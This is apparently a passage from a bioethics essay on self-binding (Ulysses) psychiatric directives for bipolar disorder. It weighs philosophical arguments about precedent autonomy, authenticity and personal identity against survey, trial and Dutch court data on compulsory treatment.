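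The two kinds of interest can coincide. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out that someone may value pleasant experience and want her whole life to reflect that, so Dworkin's theory does not automatically favour sobriety. If P had always cared more about excitement than about his children or his flat, his critical interests might be a reason to leave his mania alone.

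### A contented patient with a directive

Dworkin's test case was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She listened to the same songs again and again and could not remember her carers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, while competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had an infection that antibiotics would cure.

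On Dworkin's view, doctors should follow the document. Margo did not want her life to end in dementia, and this was a judgement about her life as a whole that she can no longer make or revise. Her pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, so it counts for less.

Rebecca Dresser, who had earlier criticised voluntary commitment contracts, thinks this gets the doctor's task wrong. The doctor has to decide how Margo's life should go from now on, and no decision can improve the years in which she held her old views. Dresser would have doctors assess an incompetent patient's present interests. Dignity and privacy matter to most competent people, but Dresser thinks it makes no sense to say they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. Withholding the antibiotics would take away a life Margo enjoys for the sake of a concern she no longer has.

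Dworkin's defenders can reply that people do satisfy past interests. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake after he has died, so an interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. But maintaining the boat harms nobody, whereas Margo would lose her life, so the example doesn't show that her earlier interest should take priority.

Much may depend on whether her directive anticipated that she would be happy. She may have pictured herself frightened and bedridden, in which case a doctor could reasonably say that the document doesn't cover her situation. *New VSED Advance Directive* (Pope, Brodoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which such gaps mattered. Margot Bentley, a nurse in British Columbia who had cared for people with Alzheimer's, wrote in 1991 that she wanted "no nourishment or liquids" if she developed an incurable illness.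 Her nursing home spoon-fed her for years after she became unresponsive, and her daughters failed to stop it in court. Bentley's directive did not mention spoon-feeding, or what staff should do if she kept opening her mouth and swallowing. Pope and colleagues therefore recommend a form on which people say what should happen if they later seem content or appear to want food.

A person who fills in that part of the form does much the same as P, who writes that staff should ignore his objections. Both foresee behaviour that will seem to contradict the directive and say how others should treat it. Nobody can then claim that the person never thought of such behaviour, but Dresser's objection remains, because Margo would have just as much to lose.

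Treating such directives as mere advice can also harm the people who write them. Pope and colleagues describe two women with early dementia who ended their lives while they still enjoyed them, and suggest that such patients act partly because they fear nobody will follow their directives later. A directive that people can rely on may therefore give the person who wrote it more good months. But this benefit alone can't settle whether the earlier self has authority, since it would equally support enforcing a directive that turned out to be a terrible mistake.

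### Patients who can still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's theory but argues that dementia need not end a person's ability to form critical interests. She divides his idea of autonomy into the ability to value things and the ability to put those values into practice. Alzheimer's can destroy the second long before the first. She describes a patient who did not know what day it was, retained nothing new and got lost on the way to the bathroom, but who wanted to volunteer for research because she thought she should help her "fellow man". This patient still had values but needed help to act on them. Jaworska thinks that as long as a person can value things, whoever decides for her should respect her present values, even when they conflict with her earlier directive.

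It is uncertain whether Margo meets this condition. Karin Jongsma, a critic of Jaworska's view, distinguishes passing wishes from values, which people develop and adjust over time. She thinks people with dementia are unlikely to have more than wishes. Sergeant replies that Margo regularly seeks out what she enjoys and treats it as important, which on some accounts is enough for valuing. He admits that nobody knows exactly when the ability to value disappears.

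Jongsma's second argument would apply even if Margo does have values. A runner who loses the use of his legs may decide to care about other things, but a patient with dementia does not decide what to forget. Jongsma concludes that Margo's remaining values should not take priority merely because they survived the disease. Sergeant answers with an invented teacher, Carl, who looked after his grandmother until she no longer recognised him. Carl tells his doctor that he would not want life-extending care if he ever reached that stage. He then loses his memories of her illness in a car crash, and when his doctor reminds him of his request, he no longer sees the point of it. Carl did not choose this change, but Sergeant thinks the doctor clearly should respect his new view, because most of our values come from parents, schooling and luck, and other people respect them because we affirm them.

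If affirming a value is enough, P's directive is hard to defend, because in mania he enthusiastically affirms his new priorities. It is even harder to defend on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view that a central part of autonomy is being able to control one's experience by making choices. On that view, anyone who can still exercise a will has a claim to have it respected, and P exercises his very forcefully when he is manic.

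Jaworska's position is easier to reconcile with P's directive. She wants surrogates to help patients act on values they can no longer act on alone. If P still loves his children while manic, but cannot see that the episode is driving them away, getting him into hospital serves one of his present values. This argument applies only if he still holds that value, and his behaviour at the time may suggest that he doesn't.

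### Returning from the episode

P knows the state he is writing about, whereas Margo had never had dementia when she signed her imagined directive. Another critic, Walsh, argues that living through dementia may change people's preferences in ways they could not have foreseen. P has been through about twenty episodes and can take account of their attractions as well as the damage they do.

Those attractions can be considerable. Delaere, in *Practical Identity*, describes a Dutch woman with probable bipolar disorder, whom he calls Alexandra. Her first episode brought terror and paranoia, and after three weeks of compulsory treatment she spent months depressed. During a later episode she reorganised her house, wrote letters to newspapers along with answers to the replies she expected, and threw the contents of her shower cubicle out of a skylight. She remembered this episode as boarding a train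 that picked up speed until it "shot through the universe", and found it fantastic and tempting. Doctors admitted her quickly this time, which considerably shortened both the disruption and her recovery. If Alexandra wrote a directive now, she would know from experience what she was giving up.

P also recovers, so the man who signed the directive will have to live with the results, as Margo's earlier self never will. In a few months he will be paying the debts and apologising to his children. Once well, he can endorse or condemn what staff did, and if he condemns it, he can change the directive before the next episode so that the mistake need not be repeated. Researchers have begun to ask patients for these later judgements, though a patient's approval may partly reflect the effects of the treatment he is judging.

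One reason to give more weight to P's judgement when he is well is that he can then take in evidence about the harm his episodes do him. When manic, he does this badly even if his memory is good. Sincerity can't decide between the two judgements, because when manic he may look back on his well self as dull and timid, and be just as sincere.

A more fundamental doubt is whether P's earlier values are still his during the episode. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* holds that respecting a person's autonomy means honouring only the desires that are currently attributable to that person. This view defeats Margo's directive, because she no longer feels her old horror of dementia. P's case depends on what "attributable" means. People still love their children while asleep or briefly delirious with fever, so P's earlier values may also remain his during the episode.

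*Binding the Self* (2023) turns this idea into a condition for Ulysses contracts. A person has the authority to make one only if her will at signing expresses the values she still holds later better than her later will does. P's request meets the condition if his concern for his children persists underneath the mania. The best evidence for this is that the concern has returned after every previous episode without anyone having to persuade him. But this evidence isn't available for a first episode, and it would weaken if P came out of an episode with different priorities and kept them.

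### Being oneself when manic

So far the argument has assumed that we can tell which values are really P's. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (van Willigenburg and Delaere, 2005) makes this question central. People often defend Ulysses contracts as a way for patients to govern themselves, which the paper calls autonomy as sovereignty. But it is odd to say that P is governing himself while two nurses hold his arms. Van Willigenburg and Delaere argue that the contracts instead protect autonomy as authenticity, by keeping a person's life guided by the concerns that make her who she is, even when she cannot follow them herself.

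Delaere later proposed a way to identify these concerns. On his account, a person makes herself who she is partly by understanding her life as a continuing story. That story should hang together, fit the facts and make sense to other people, and she should identify with it in a fairly stable way. Alexandra's letters to the newspapers made perfect sense to her, but they linked facts in ways nobody else could follow and had little to do with her plans before or after the episode. Delaere therefore gives more authority to the story she tells when well. He thinks this justifies Ulysses contracts for recurrent psychosis, but finds no good argument for following the directives of people with severe Alzheimer's disease.

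Widdershoven and Berghmans also think in terms of narrative, but give the doctor a larger part in it. They see a Ulysses contract as part of a continuing story through which patient and doctor try to understand and control the patient's crises. This suggests a different test of a directive's authority. If P and his psychiatrist have talked through every admission and amended the document each time, it has a strong claim on both of them. Its claim is much weaker if he signed a form ten years ago and nobody has mentioned it since, even if his deepest concerns have never changed. However, the psychiatrist may have too much influence over which story they tell.

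Both accounts have trouble with people who identify with their manic selves. Delaere draws on Dutch interviews with patients, relatives and psychiatrists. One patient compared herself during an episode to a cupboard that had fallen over and spilled its drawers, and wanted to keep the experience out of her life story. Another compared herself to a difficult, overtired child and, when asked whether she was herself when mad, said the child was part of her. She did not want doctors to dismiss her madness as a symptom, because it helped her deal with her past and she thought she would become "an icicle" without it.

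This woman's account is an objection to doctors who assume that the "real" patient always wants treatment. It also gives some support to Lundahl and colleagues' suspicion that doctors call a wish authentic when they like its consequences. But it is no reason to stop P from binding himself, since nobody has to write a directive. She could also write a limited one, asking to be left alone while she was merely exuberant and to be helped once she had gone several nights without sleep.

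A person who identifies with her mania only while she is manic is a harder case. Delaere's test of coherence counts against her, but it would also count against a banker who suddenly converted to a religion, gave away his house and might be unable to explain himself to his friends. Checking whether their beliefs fit the facts helps to separate the two cases, since the convert need not have any false beliefs about his bank balance, but some manic decisions don't rest on false beliefs either. Delaere concedes that it is hard to say at what point someone's story about her own life becomes defective.

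Dings and Golova (2026), in *‘Is it me or my illness?’*, give a reason to expect this difficulty. They review work on "self-illness ambiguity", or trouble distinguishing oneself from one's disorder. In the early 1990s the sociologist David Karp heard people at self-help groups wonder whether they were avoiding a job because they disliked it or because they were ill. Dings and Golova distinguish two questions such people may be asking, one about identity (how the disorder relates to who they are) and one about agency (whether to attribute a particular action or desire to themselves or to the disorder).

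Dings and Golova illustrate the answers with an invented autistic man, Peter. He regards his intense interests as his own, his sensory overload as something that happens to him, and other traits as somewhere in between. They warn clinicians against treating a disorder as separate from the person, and against making patients choose between "me" and "my illness" when neither answer fits. They also distinguish how people understand themselves on reflection from how they experience themselves in daily life, and the two often differ. A directive records only the reflective view, which is a reason for P to discuss it with people who see him every day.

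Their work counts against any version of the authenticity account that needs a clean division between P and his mania, but it is less of a threat to the directive itself. P can write that he wants treatment when his all-night talk about philosophy comes with unpaid bills and strangers in the flat, without deciding whether the man who talks that way is really him. The directive then depends on what he wants to happen in those circumstances, and his doctors can follow it without a theory of his true self.

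### Whether the patient is still the same person

A more radical objection is that the person who wrote the directive may no longer exist. It draws on Derek Parfit's work on what makes someone the same person over time, and Dresser used a version of it against advance directives. In outline:

1. A person continues to exist only while there is enough psychological continuity, such as memories, intentions and character that carry over from day to day.
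2. Some illnesses destroy so much of it that a different person results.
3. Nobody has the authority to decide how others may treat a different person.
4. So the directive cannot bind the patient.

Parfit's nobleman asked his wife to regard him, if he lost his socialist ideals, as a corrupted later self and not as the man she had made her promise to. Most people would say that he had just changed his politics. Someone who loses their ideals still keeps a great deal, including their memories, habits and ability to argue about the change.

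Mania leaves most of this in place too. P recognises his children, knows where he lives and can often remember the episode afterwards. The 17 psychiatrists in the Dutch interviews tended to describe a psychotic patient as the same person in a different state. The patients Delaere quotes did not think they had become somebody else either. He has Alexandra say of her future self, "Whoever that deranged woman would be, after all, it would be me."

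The objection also has bizarre consequences for an illness that comes and goes. If mania produced a new person, curing it would end that person's existence, and P's doctors would have done this about twenty times. The original P would also have to stop existing and return a few months later, and would then owe money that a different person had borrowed.

Delaere thinks that a patient in severe psychosis can lose track of past and future to such an extent that, on his narrative theory, she is temporarily hardly a person. Even on this view, she has not become someone else. But "hardly a person" is an uncomfortable description of a frightened patient, and treating her can be justified without it. It is enough to claim that she cannot at present connect her choices with the rest of her life.

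Late dementia is a better case for the objection, because the lost memories and commitments do not come back. Even here, the objection leads to an awkward choice, which Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out in *Deciding for Others* (1990). If the patient is a different person, the earlier person's directive has no more authority over her than a stranger's would. But the change might be so severe that the patient is no longer a person at all. Buchanan and Brock thought that the earlier self then had "something like a property right" over what remained, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. So a moderate loss of continuity would defeat the directive, while a greater loss would restore its force. Unlike a corpse, however, a patient in late dementia may still enjoy music or feel pain.

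The first premise is also open to doubt. The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that we may essentially be conscious minds of a simpler kind than persons, and that such minds could survive the loss of everything that makes us persons. Sergeant follows Nancy Rhoden, who co-published J.S.'s case, in considering a person's history and relationships as well as her present mental state. Hart (2025), in *Research Advance Directives*, adds that taste, gestures, love of music and care for others can outlast memory. In practice, families and courts seem to treat someone like Margo as the same person. Her savings still belong to her, and her relatives don't think they are visiting a stranger.

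If Margo remains the same person, Dresser's argument from identity fails, but her argument from present interests is unaffected. The philosopher Jeff McMahan restates part of the worry about identity without claiming that anyone ceases to exist. He argues that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological ties weaken. Margo's earlier self would then have only a slight stake in what happens to her now. McMahan nevertheless sides with the earlier self, partly because her interests belong to a much longer and more unified part of Margo's life and because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on.

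Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, disagrees about how much each side has at stake. She argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient has a vital, present interest in surviving. This seems the better view of Margo's case, at least if she is as happy as Firlik reported. The argument counts much less against P's directive, because his psychological ties across an episode are strong and his doctors are asking him to give up some weeks of freedom, after which he gets his life back.

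Hart takes a middle position, distinguishing "sovereign" directives, which prevail over what the patient now wants, from "supplemental" ones, which only add weight to it. He wants directives about joining dementia research to be supplemental, so that they let willing patients take part without ever forcing unwilling ones. A supplemental directive would suit Margo's situation quite well but would be useless to P, who needs a sovereign one because he expects to be unwilling.

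### Losing one's judgement and changing one's mind

Carl and the manic P both reject what they once asked for, but Carl can decide competently. When his doctor reminds him of his old request, he understands it but no longer agrees. If P's doctor reminds him that he lost all his furniture last time, P can repeat the fact but cannot see that it has anything to do with him. Brain implants can make this distinction harder to apply, because a device that changes a patient's mind may also affect his judgement or teach him something new.

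*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) reports on a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in his brain to relieve his symptoms. Three years later the stimulation made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the competence to make decisions. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. According to Leentjens (2017), the disease eventually left him a choice between being bedridden with a clear mind and being reasonably mobile but disinhibited, and he chose to be mobile.

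If he made this choice with the stimulation turned down, he made something like P's directive in reverse. While competent, he asked doctors to leave him in a state in which he would not be competent. Precedent autonomy supports his request just as it supports P's. He had already been through the mania, knew the harm it had done him, and judged that being confined to bed was worse. A doctor who honours only the directives that lead back to sanity relies on a view about which lives are better, not on the authority of earlier wishes.

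In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) reports two readings of the case. The philosopher Walter Glannon sees a paradox of autonomy, because the patient autonomously consents to a treatment that takes away his capacity to decide whether to continue it. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more authentic with the stimulator on and found life without it alienating. Richter objects that this is speculation unless the patient says so himself. The timing also matters, because if he calls the stimulated state his true self only while he is in it, his doctors have the same problem as with a manic patient. Unlike P's psychiatrist, they can turn the stimulation down and ask him again, but he would then have severe symptoms for a time.

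The implant user discussed in *Consent in flux* agreed before surgery to have the implant removed and now refuses, but her judgement is intact. A participant in an earlier study, who controlled a robotic arm with her thoughts, described how within days she went from saying that she had moved the robotic arm to saying "I moved my arm". Another woman, patient R, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After doctors removed it against her will, she said she had lost a part of herself that nothing could replace. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, conclude that the removal interrupted her sense of agency and of self.

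*Consent in flux* distinguishes whether the user's original consent was valid from whether it still authorises removing the device. She may have understood everything she could have been told about the surgery without knowing what it would be like to depend on the device. The paper rejects the reply that her signature should work like an advance directive, because a directive does not ordinarily bind a competent person who has changed her mind. A change of preference after surgery is not evidence that she has lost capacity.

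Another reason not to treat her signature as a Ulysses contract is that she accepted removal as a condition of joining the study, not because she expected to want the device for bad reasons. Holding her to it would therefore not protect any plan of her own. The paper proposes that she should be able to leave the research and keep the implant, with continuing support, and that researchers should ask for her consent again at intervals.

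| Person | Competent when rejecting or living under the earlier decision? | Knew the later state when deciding? | Will the earlier outlook return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P in full-blown mania | Usually not | Yes, from about twenty episodes | Yes, after the episode |
| Margo | No | No | No |
| Parfit's nobleman | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Parkinson's patient | Not while the stimulation keeps him manic | Yes | Yes, if doctors turn the stimulation down |
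| Implant user | Yes | No | Probably not |

The question is harder when an implant changes a patient's personality but leaves him competent. Richter imagines a patient who, before the operation, asks doctors to remove the device if his personality changes gravely. Afterwards he becomes unkind to everyone around him but feels entirely himself. Richter thinks an advance instruction could help in an untreatable manic state, but that removing the device from this patient would intrude too far on his autonomy, despite his earlier request.

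*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) distinguishes the authenticity of a person's traits from that of his values, which is useful in such a case. If the man has become brusque but still wants to be a good father, his earlier instruction reflects something he still cares about, and his doctors can appeal to that when they talk to him. If he no longer cares about being a good father, he may have changed his mind because of something he did not choose, as Carl did. Either way, the instruction alone would not justify surgery if he is competent and refuses it.

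His doctors might want to switch the device off for a day and ask what he thinks then. That would be sensible if they suspected mania. But if he has come to rely on the implant to think and act, switching it off may impair him too, and they would have no neutral condition in which to ask him.

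## What surveys, trials and court figures show

Philosophers and lawyers had argued about requests like P's for decades before a London-based team ran a large survey of patients' views on self-binding directives with Bipolar UK, Britain's largest charity for people with bipolar disorder. Until then, researchers had published almost nothing on those views apart from three very small interview studies.

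### What people with bipolar disorder say they want

In October 2017 the charity emailed a questionnaire about advance planning to the 20,134 people on its mailing list and kept the survey open for six weeks. The results cover 932 people who said that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77%) thought a "self-binding statement" was definitely or probably a good idea, 90 (10%) thought it definitely or probably was not, 120 (13%) chose the middle option, and three skipped the question.

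The questionnaire then asked people why they held this view, and 621 replied. Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed the answers in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. They excluded 56 answers that were too brief or inconsistent to show that the respondent understood the idea, which left 565. Many people gave more than one reason, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

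| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I am unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking when I am unwell is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Benefits of principle, such as more control | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Practical harms | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Harms of principle, such as lost control or rights | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
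| Worries about writing the document or carrying it out | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters wrote much more about what happens to their thinking than about benefits. One who had previously been detained said of their views when well and when unwell, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." This is close to Delaere's reason for giving more authority to the story a person tells when well, and it suggests that many patients already think about their episodes this way.

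Some opponents defended their judgement during episodes, but eight of the 65 agreed that illness distorts their thinking and still rejected the idea. Only 34 of all 565 people raised concerns of principle, which matter most to the UN committee. Nearly all the undecided respondents worried about whether the arrangement would work.

The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. Including carers, who had their own version, 1,131 people finished a questionnaire, or 5.6% of the mailing list. Another 2,287 opened it but did not finish. People who like planning ahead were presumably more likely to complete a long questionnaire on the subject, so the survey does not show that 77% of people with bipolar disorder want self-binding directives.

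The people who gave reasons were also unrepresentative. About two-thirds had a degree or similar qualification, and 492 of the 565 were white British. Only six described themselves as Black British, Black African or Black Caribbean. Schwarz, Meier-Diedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* that British psychiatrists detain a disproportionate number of people from ethnic minorities. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about some of the people a new route to detention would affect most.

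The idea also appealed to survey respondents who had experienced detention. A third of those who gave reasons had been detained at least once, and 85% of them were in favour, compared with 80% of the rest. The difference is small, and people who came away from detention hating psychiatry may not join a charity's mailing list. Even so, many of the supporters knew from experience what compulsory care is like.

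The wording of the question is a more serious problem. It began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which could have encouraged people to agree. It then explained that someone making such a statement wants staff to respect their advance care plan "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". It did not mention detention, injections or force, or say whether the person would still have capacity when staff overruled them.

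A plan can also refuse treatment. The questionnaire's introduction described the existing English law on advance decisions, which are binding only as refusals. Someone who, like Nancy Hargrave, wanted staff to stick to her refusal of all psychiatric medication could therefore have answered "definitely yes" without wanting to be admitted to hospital. The 77% is good evidence that the respondents wanted their plans followed even if they changed their minds during an episode, but much weaker evidence that they wanted what P wants.

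Gergel and colleagues go further, saying that most respondents endorsed involuntary treatment based on impaired decision-making and that this challenges the UN committee's view that such treatment inherently violates human rights. The free-text answers give this some support, because many respondents described their own refusals during episodes as mistaken. However, a rights objection does not depend on how many people share it. The committee could reply that most people's willingness to give up a protection does not justify taking it away from the others.

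That reply works better against compulsory treatment in general than against self-binding directives, which nobody has to write. To justify offering them, a legislature needs to know only that a fair number of patients, not necessarily most, want one and that the others will not be pressured to sign. The survey is good enough to establish the demand, which also has some independent support. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites a review by Esther Braun and colleagues, who found that patients generally prefer psychiatric advance directives to be legally binding and revocable only while the patient is competent.

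### Worries about practice and worries about principle

To learn what happens when people actually have self-binding directives, a Dutch team interviewed seven patients with directives, 13 professionals who had worked with such patients, and one policy expert between February 2020 and October 2021. Their study, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, seems to have been the first to interview people with experience of legally enforceable directives. Some of the patients had only recently written theirs, while one had had a directive for 13 years.

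Several people described having partly solved P's problem. One patient said that the ordinary law required staff to wait until a patient was dangerous, and "I just don't reach that level". Another had used the directive to rule out a hospital because they knew too many people there. A psychologist described a patient who had asked for medication as early as possible because waiting could double both her stay and her recovery time.

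Some interviewees thought the directives also reduced compulsion. A psychiatrist or relative can show the patient what he wrote when he was well, and he may then agree to treatment. The policy expert said that having the document gave some people enough peace of mind to carry on with treatment as outpatients. If this happens often, counting how many times staff use a directive against a patient's will misses much of its effect.

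The problems they described were mostly mundane. A patient might ask for something the hospital could not provide, or staff might not find the document in time. Patients felt let down when staff did not follow their directive. People rarely evaluated or updated a directive once it was written, which is a bigger problem if, as Widdershoven and Berghmans think, its authority depends on a continuing conversation between patient and doctor.

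*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* reports on interviews in Germany with six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals, and on a discussion with five researchers in mental health ethics and law. German law has no specific provision for self-binding, so the interviewees were mostly imagining how it would work, though some had strong memories to draw on. One patient described a manic episode in which colleagues tried and failed to have a legal guardian appointed. The patient "really destroyed a lot of things" and afterwards often wished that the colleagues had succeeded.

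The Germans tended to see early admission as help, even when it was involuntary, but were more critical of forcing medication on someone at an early stage. Some hoped that a supportive ward would make forced medication unnecessary if the patient arrived soon enough. Neither the survey nor most of the philosophical debate distinguishes between admission and medication in this way. A directive could easily do so by authorising a week on a ward but no injections. This would make it much easier to reconcile with Sun's concern for bodily integrity, but less useful to someone like P if he needs medication to end an episode.

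Researchers from the two countries then joined the British group to compare results in an article also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. They found that patients, relatives and professionals in all three countries mentioned many of the same benefits and problems, and concentrated on practical difficulties. Few or none worried that the patient might be a different person from the one who signed, or that the earlier consent might have expired. The main concern they shared with the theorists was that relatives or professionals might pressure someone to sign.

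Some of the differences between countries had fairly clear causes. Professionals in Germany, where doctors may not override an advance directive by appealing to the patient's welfare, were the most worried about losing the freedom to adapt treatment. Dutch and British participants worried more about finding a bed. Even a well-drafted English directive could fail if the ward was full. In 2021 the UK had 0.34 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people, the Netherlands 0.79 and Germany 1.30.

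The comparison does not show that the philosophers are wrong, because interviewees rarely bring up personal identity unprompted, and an objection can be sound even if nobody in a sample of this size thinks of it. The researchers also partly drew the line between practice and principle themselves. They class difficulty in assessing capacity as a practical challenge, but if assessors get it wrong, staff will use force on someone who was entitled to refuse, which is what opponents object to in principle. The researchers accept that some of their practical challenges have ethical implications.

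Its summary looks too favourable on coercion. According to the summary, participants had few or no worries about an increase in coercion, yet participants in the German study identified more coercion through misuse of directives as one of five risks.

The samples also lean towards supporters. The Dutch team recruited patients through psychiatrists who had experience with self-binding directives, so a patient who had broken off contact with their psychiatrist after a directive went badly would probably never have heard of the study. The German team recruited partly through self-help groups. The interviews can show how directives help and fail, but not how often.

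### What the trials tested

The evidence on whether planning ahead reduces compulsory admission is better, because it includes several randomised trials. These trials tested ordinary psychiatric advance directives or joint crisis plans, in which a patient and the treatment team agree on what should happen in the next crisis, but none tested a self-binding clause.

In a trial of 160 people in southern England, published in 2004, 13% of those offered a joint crisis plan were later compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of the others. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues then ran a larger trial, CRIMSON, published in 2013, of 569 people in England with psychotic disorders who had been in hospital within the previous two years. Half were offered a meeting with their clinicians, led by an independent facilitator, to draw up a plan. Over the next 18 months, 18% of this group were admitted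 compulsorily, compared with 20% of the group receiving usual care.

A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but CRIMSON does not rule out a benefit from crisis plans. Given the 20% rate under usual care, its results are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 26% among people offered a plan. Patients in the plan group also reported slightly better relationships with their clinicians.

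In 2022 Aurélie Tinland and colleagues published a French trial in which offering people a peer worker's help with a directive reduced compulsory admissions. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or the more severe form of bipolar disorder, and all had been compulsorily admitted to hospital in the past year. Half were offered the help of a peer worker, a person with their own experience of mental illness whom the team had trained for the role. The others received information about directives and could write one without this help. Within 12 months, 27% of the group offered a peer worker had been compulsorily admitted, compared with 40% of the other group, or about one person fewer for every eight offered a peer worker.

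Total admissions, voluntary and compulsory together, did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that people with directives still went into hospital but were more likely to agree to it. The Dutch interviewees had described something similar.

The French trial might have succeeded where CRIMSON did not because its participants were at much higher risk, so there were more compulsory admissions to prevent. Unlike CRIMSON, it also used peers to help patients write their directives. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that patients may speak more openly to someone who has been through a similar experience than to relatives or clinicians, who may want different things from treatment. Since people in the comparison group could also write directives, the trial is better evidence for peer support in writing a directive than for the document by itself.

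Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate trials, found that compulsory admissions fell by about a quarter on average. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites both the 25% reduction found by Emma Molyneaux and colleagues and the 23% reduction found by de Jong and colleagues. These are relative reductions, so if 20 people in 100 would otherwise have been admitted by force, a 25% reduction brings this down to 15. Both analyses rest largely on the same few trials, including CRIMSON, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

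American evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues at Duke University followed 147 people who completed a psychiatric advance directive and 92 who did not, for up to two years. Those with a directive had about half the odds of being subjected to coercive measures in a crisis, including handcuffs, seclusion, restraint and forced medication. But people who complete a legal document may be better organised, or have a better relationship with their clinicians, than people who don't. Either would make coercion less likely even if the directive had no effect.

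Newer research is mostly about how to get directives written and found. In 2025 Schwarz and colleagues still described the French trial as recent. They report that a German project is testing directives that patients can share online with clinicians and relatives, and that a British project is piloting directives adapted for people from sub-Saharan Africa and the Caribbean.

Judging by the trials, helping people to plan for a crisis probably does them no harm and may well reduce compulsion. This is a reason to offer P help with an ordinary directive before a self-binding one, in case it is enough. The trials do not show that force benefits patients who have asked for it in advance, because nobody in them was subjected to force on the basis of such a request.

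The trials also counted every compulsory admission as a failure, whereas P would count one in the first week of an episode as a success. A trial of self-binding directives would have to measure the total time patients spent in hospital, the damage to their finances and relationships, how often staff overrode patients who still had capacity, and what patients thought afterwards.

### What patients think after compulsory treatment

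Several of the arguments for self-binding depend heavily on patients' later judgements. Hallich even makes later consent the test of whether treating someone under a directive was right. Nobody seems to have published an approval rate for people treated under self-binding directives, so the closest evidence comes from people detained under ordinary mental health law. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* summarises this research as showing that a "substantial proportion" thought their involuntary treatment was justified, which is accurate, although a substantial proportion did not think so.

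In the largest study, which Stefan Priebe and colleagues published in 2010, researchers interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries shortly after admission. Three months later, when they had lost touch with 713 of the patients (31%), they asked the rest whether the admission had been right. The share who said yes ranged from 46% in one country to 86% in another.

An English study by Priebe and others, with a longer follow-up, found less approval. It began with 778 involuntary patients, but the researchers re-interviewed only about half of them a year later. Of those, 40% thought their original admission had been justified.

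The researchers failed to reach about half of the original group, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 20%, if all the missing people disapproved, to about 69%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to guess whether most of them approved. Some may have avoided the interview because they were still angry, and others because they had recovered and wanted to forget the experience.

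These figures should worry anyone who believes what psychiatrists sometimes call the "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment, that patients usually come round. In the English study, most of the patients whom the researchers reached were not thankful. But the figures are a poor guide to how P would react. Few if any of these patients had asked for compulsion, whereas P has had the same opinion of his episodes for years and would have chosen the treatment himself. One patient in the German study expected that having chosen compulsory treatment would make a great difference to how it felt in retrospect: "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak". It probably would, but this patient had not tried it.

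P's approval afterwards would not be conclusive, partly because he would be speaking to clinicians he still depended on. Disapproval would be more informative. If a man asks for early treatment, gets it and then says when well that it was a mistake, his own reason for the directive has failed. A health service that allows self-binding could learn a lot by having someone outside the treating team ask every such patient whether they approve of what was done, and by publishing how many patients it could not reach.

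### Three authorisations a month

The Netherlands could collect these verdicts fairly easily, because there would be so few of them. Ministerie van VWS's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023*, a Dutch health ministry monitoring report, gives what appear to be the latest figures. In 2023 Dutch courts made about three decisions a month on compulsory care based on a self-binding directive, up from about two a month in 2022. That was roughly one in 430 of the 15,655 decisions, including refusals, that the courts made that year on care authorisations of all kinds.

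That comparison exaggerates how rare they are, because 59% of the decisions followed on from an earlier authorisation for the same person. Only 17%, about 2,700, were ordinary first-time authorisations. There was one decision based on a self-binding directive for about every 75 first-time authorisations, which is still very few for an arrangement that Dutch law has allowed since 2008.

There are more directives than court cases. The public prosecution service registered 250 new directives in 2023. Some of the people who wrote them will have stayed well, and others may have accepted treatment when reminded of what they had written. Court figures alone can't show whether a directive worked without having to be enforced or staff never used it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the 250 people and record what happened in each one's next episode.

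Even so, 250 a year is a small number. One explanation is the wait for a judge's decision. According to the ministry, preparing a first-time application took 27.7 days on average in 2023, and the court then took almost 13 more to decide, for a total of about 40 days. People with mania often regain capacity in about a month, so a judge could authorise early treatment for an episode that was nearly over. Patients who deteriorate quickly need an emergency measure in the meantime, and mayors issued 8,672 of those in 2023. Patients who know this may reasonably doubt that a directive is worth making.

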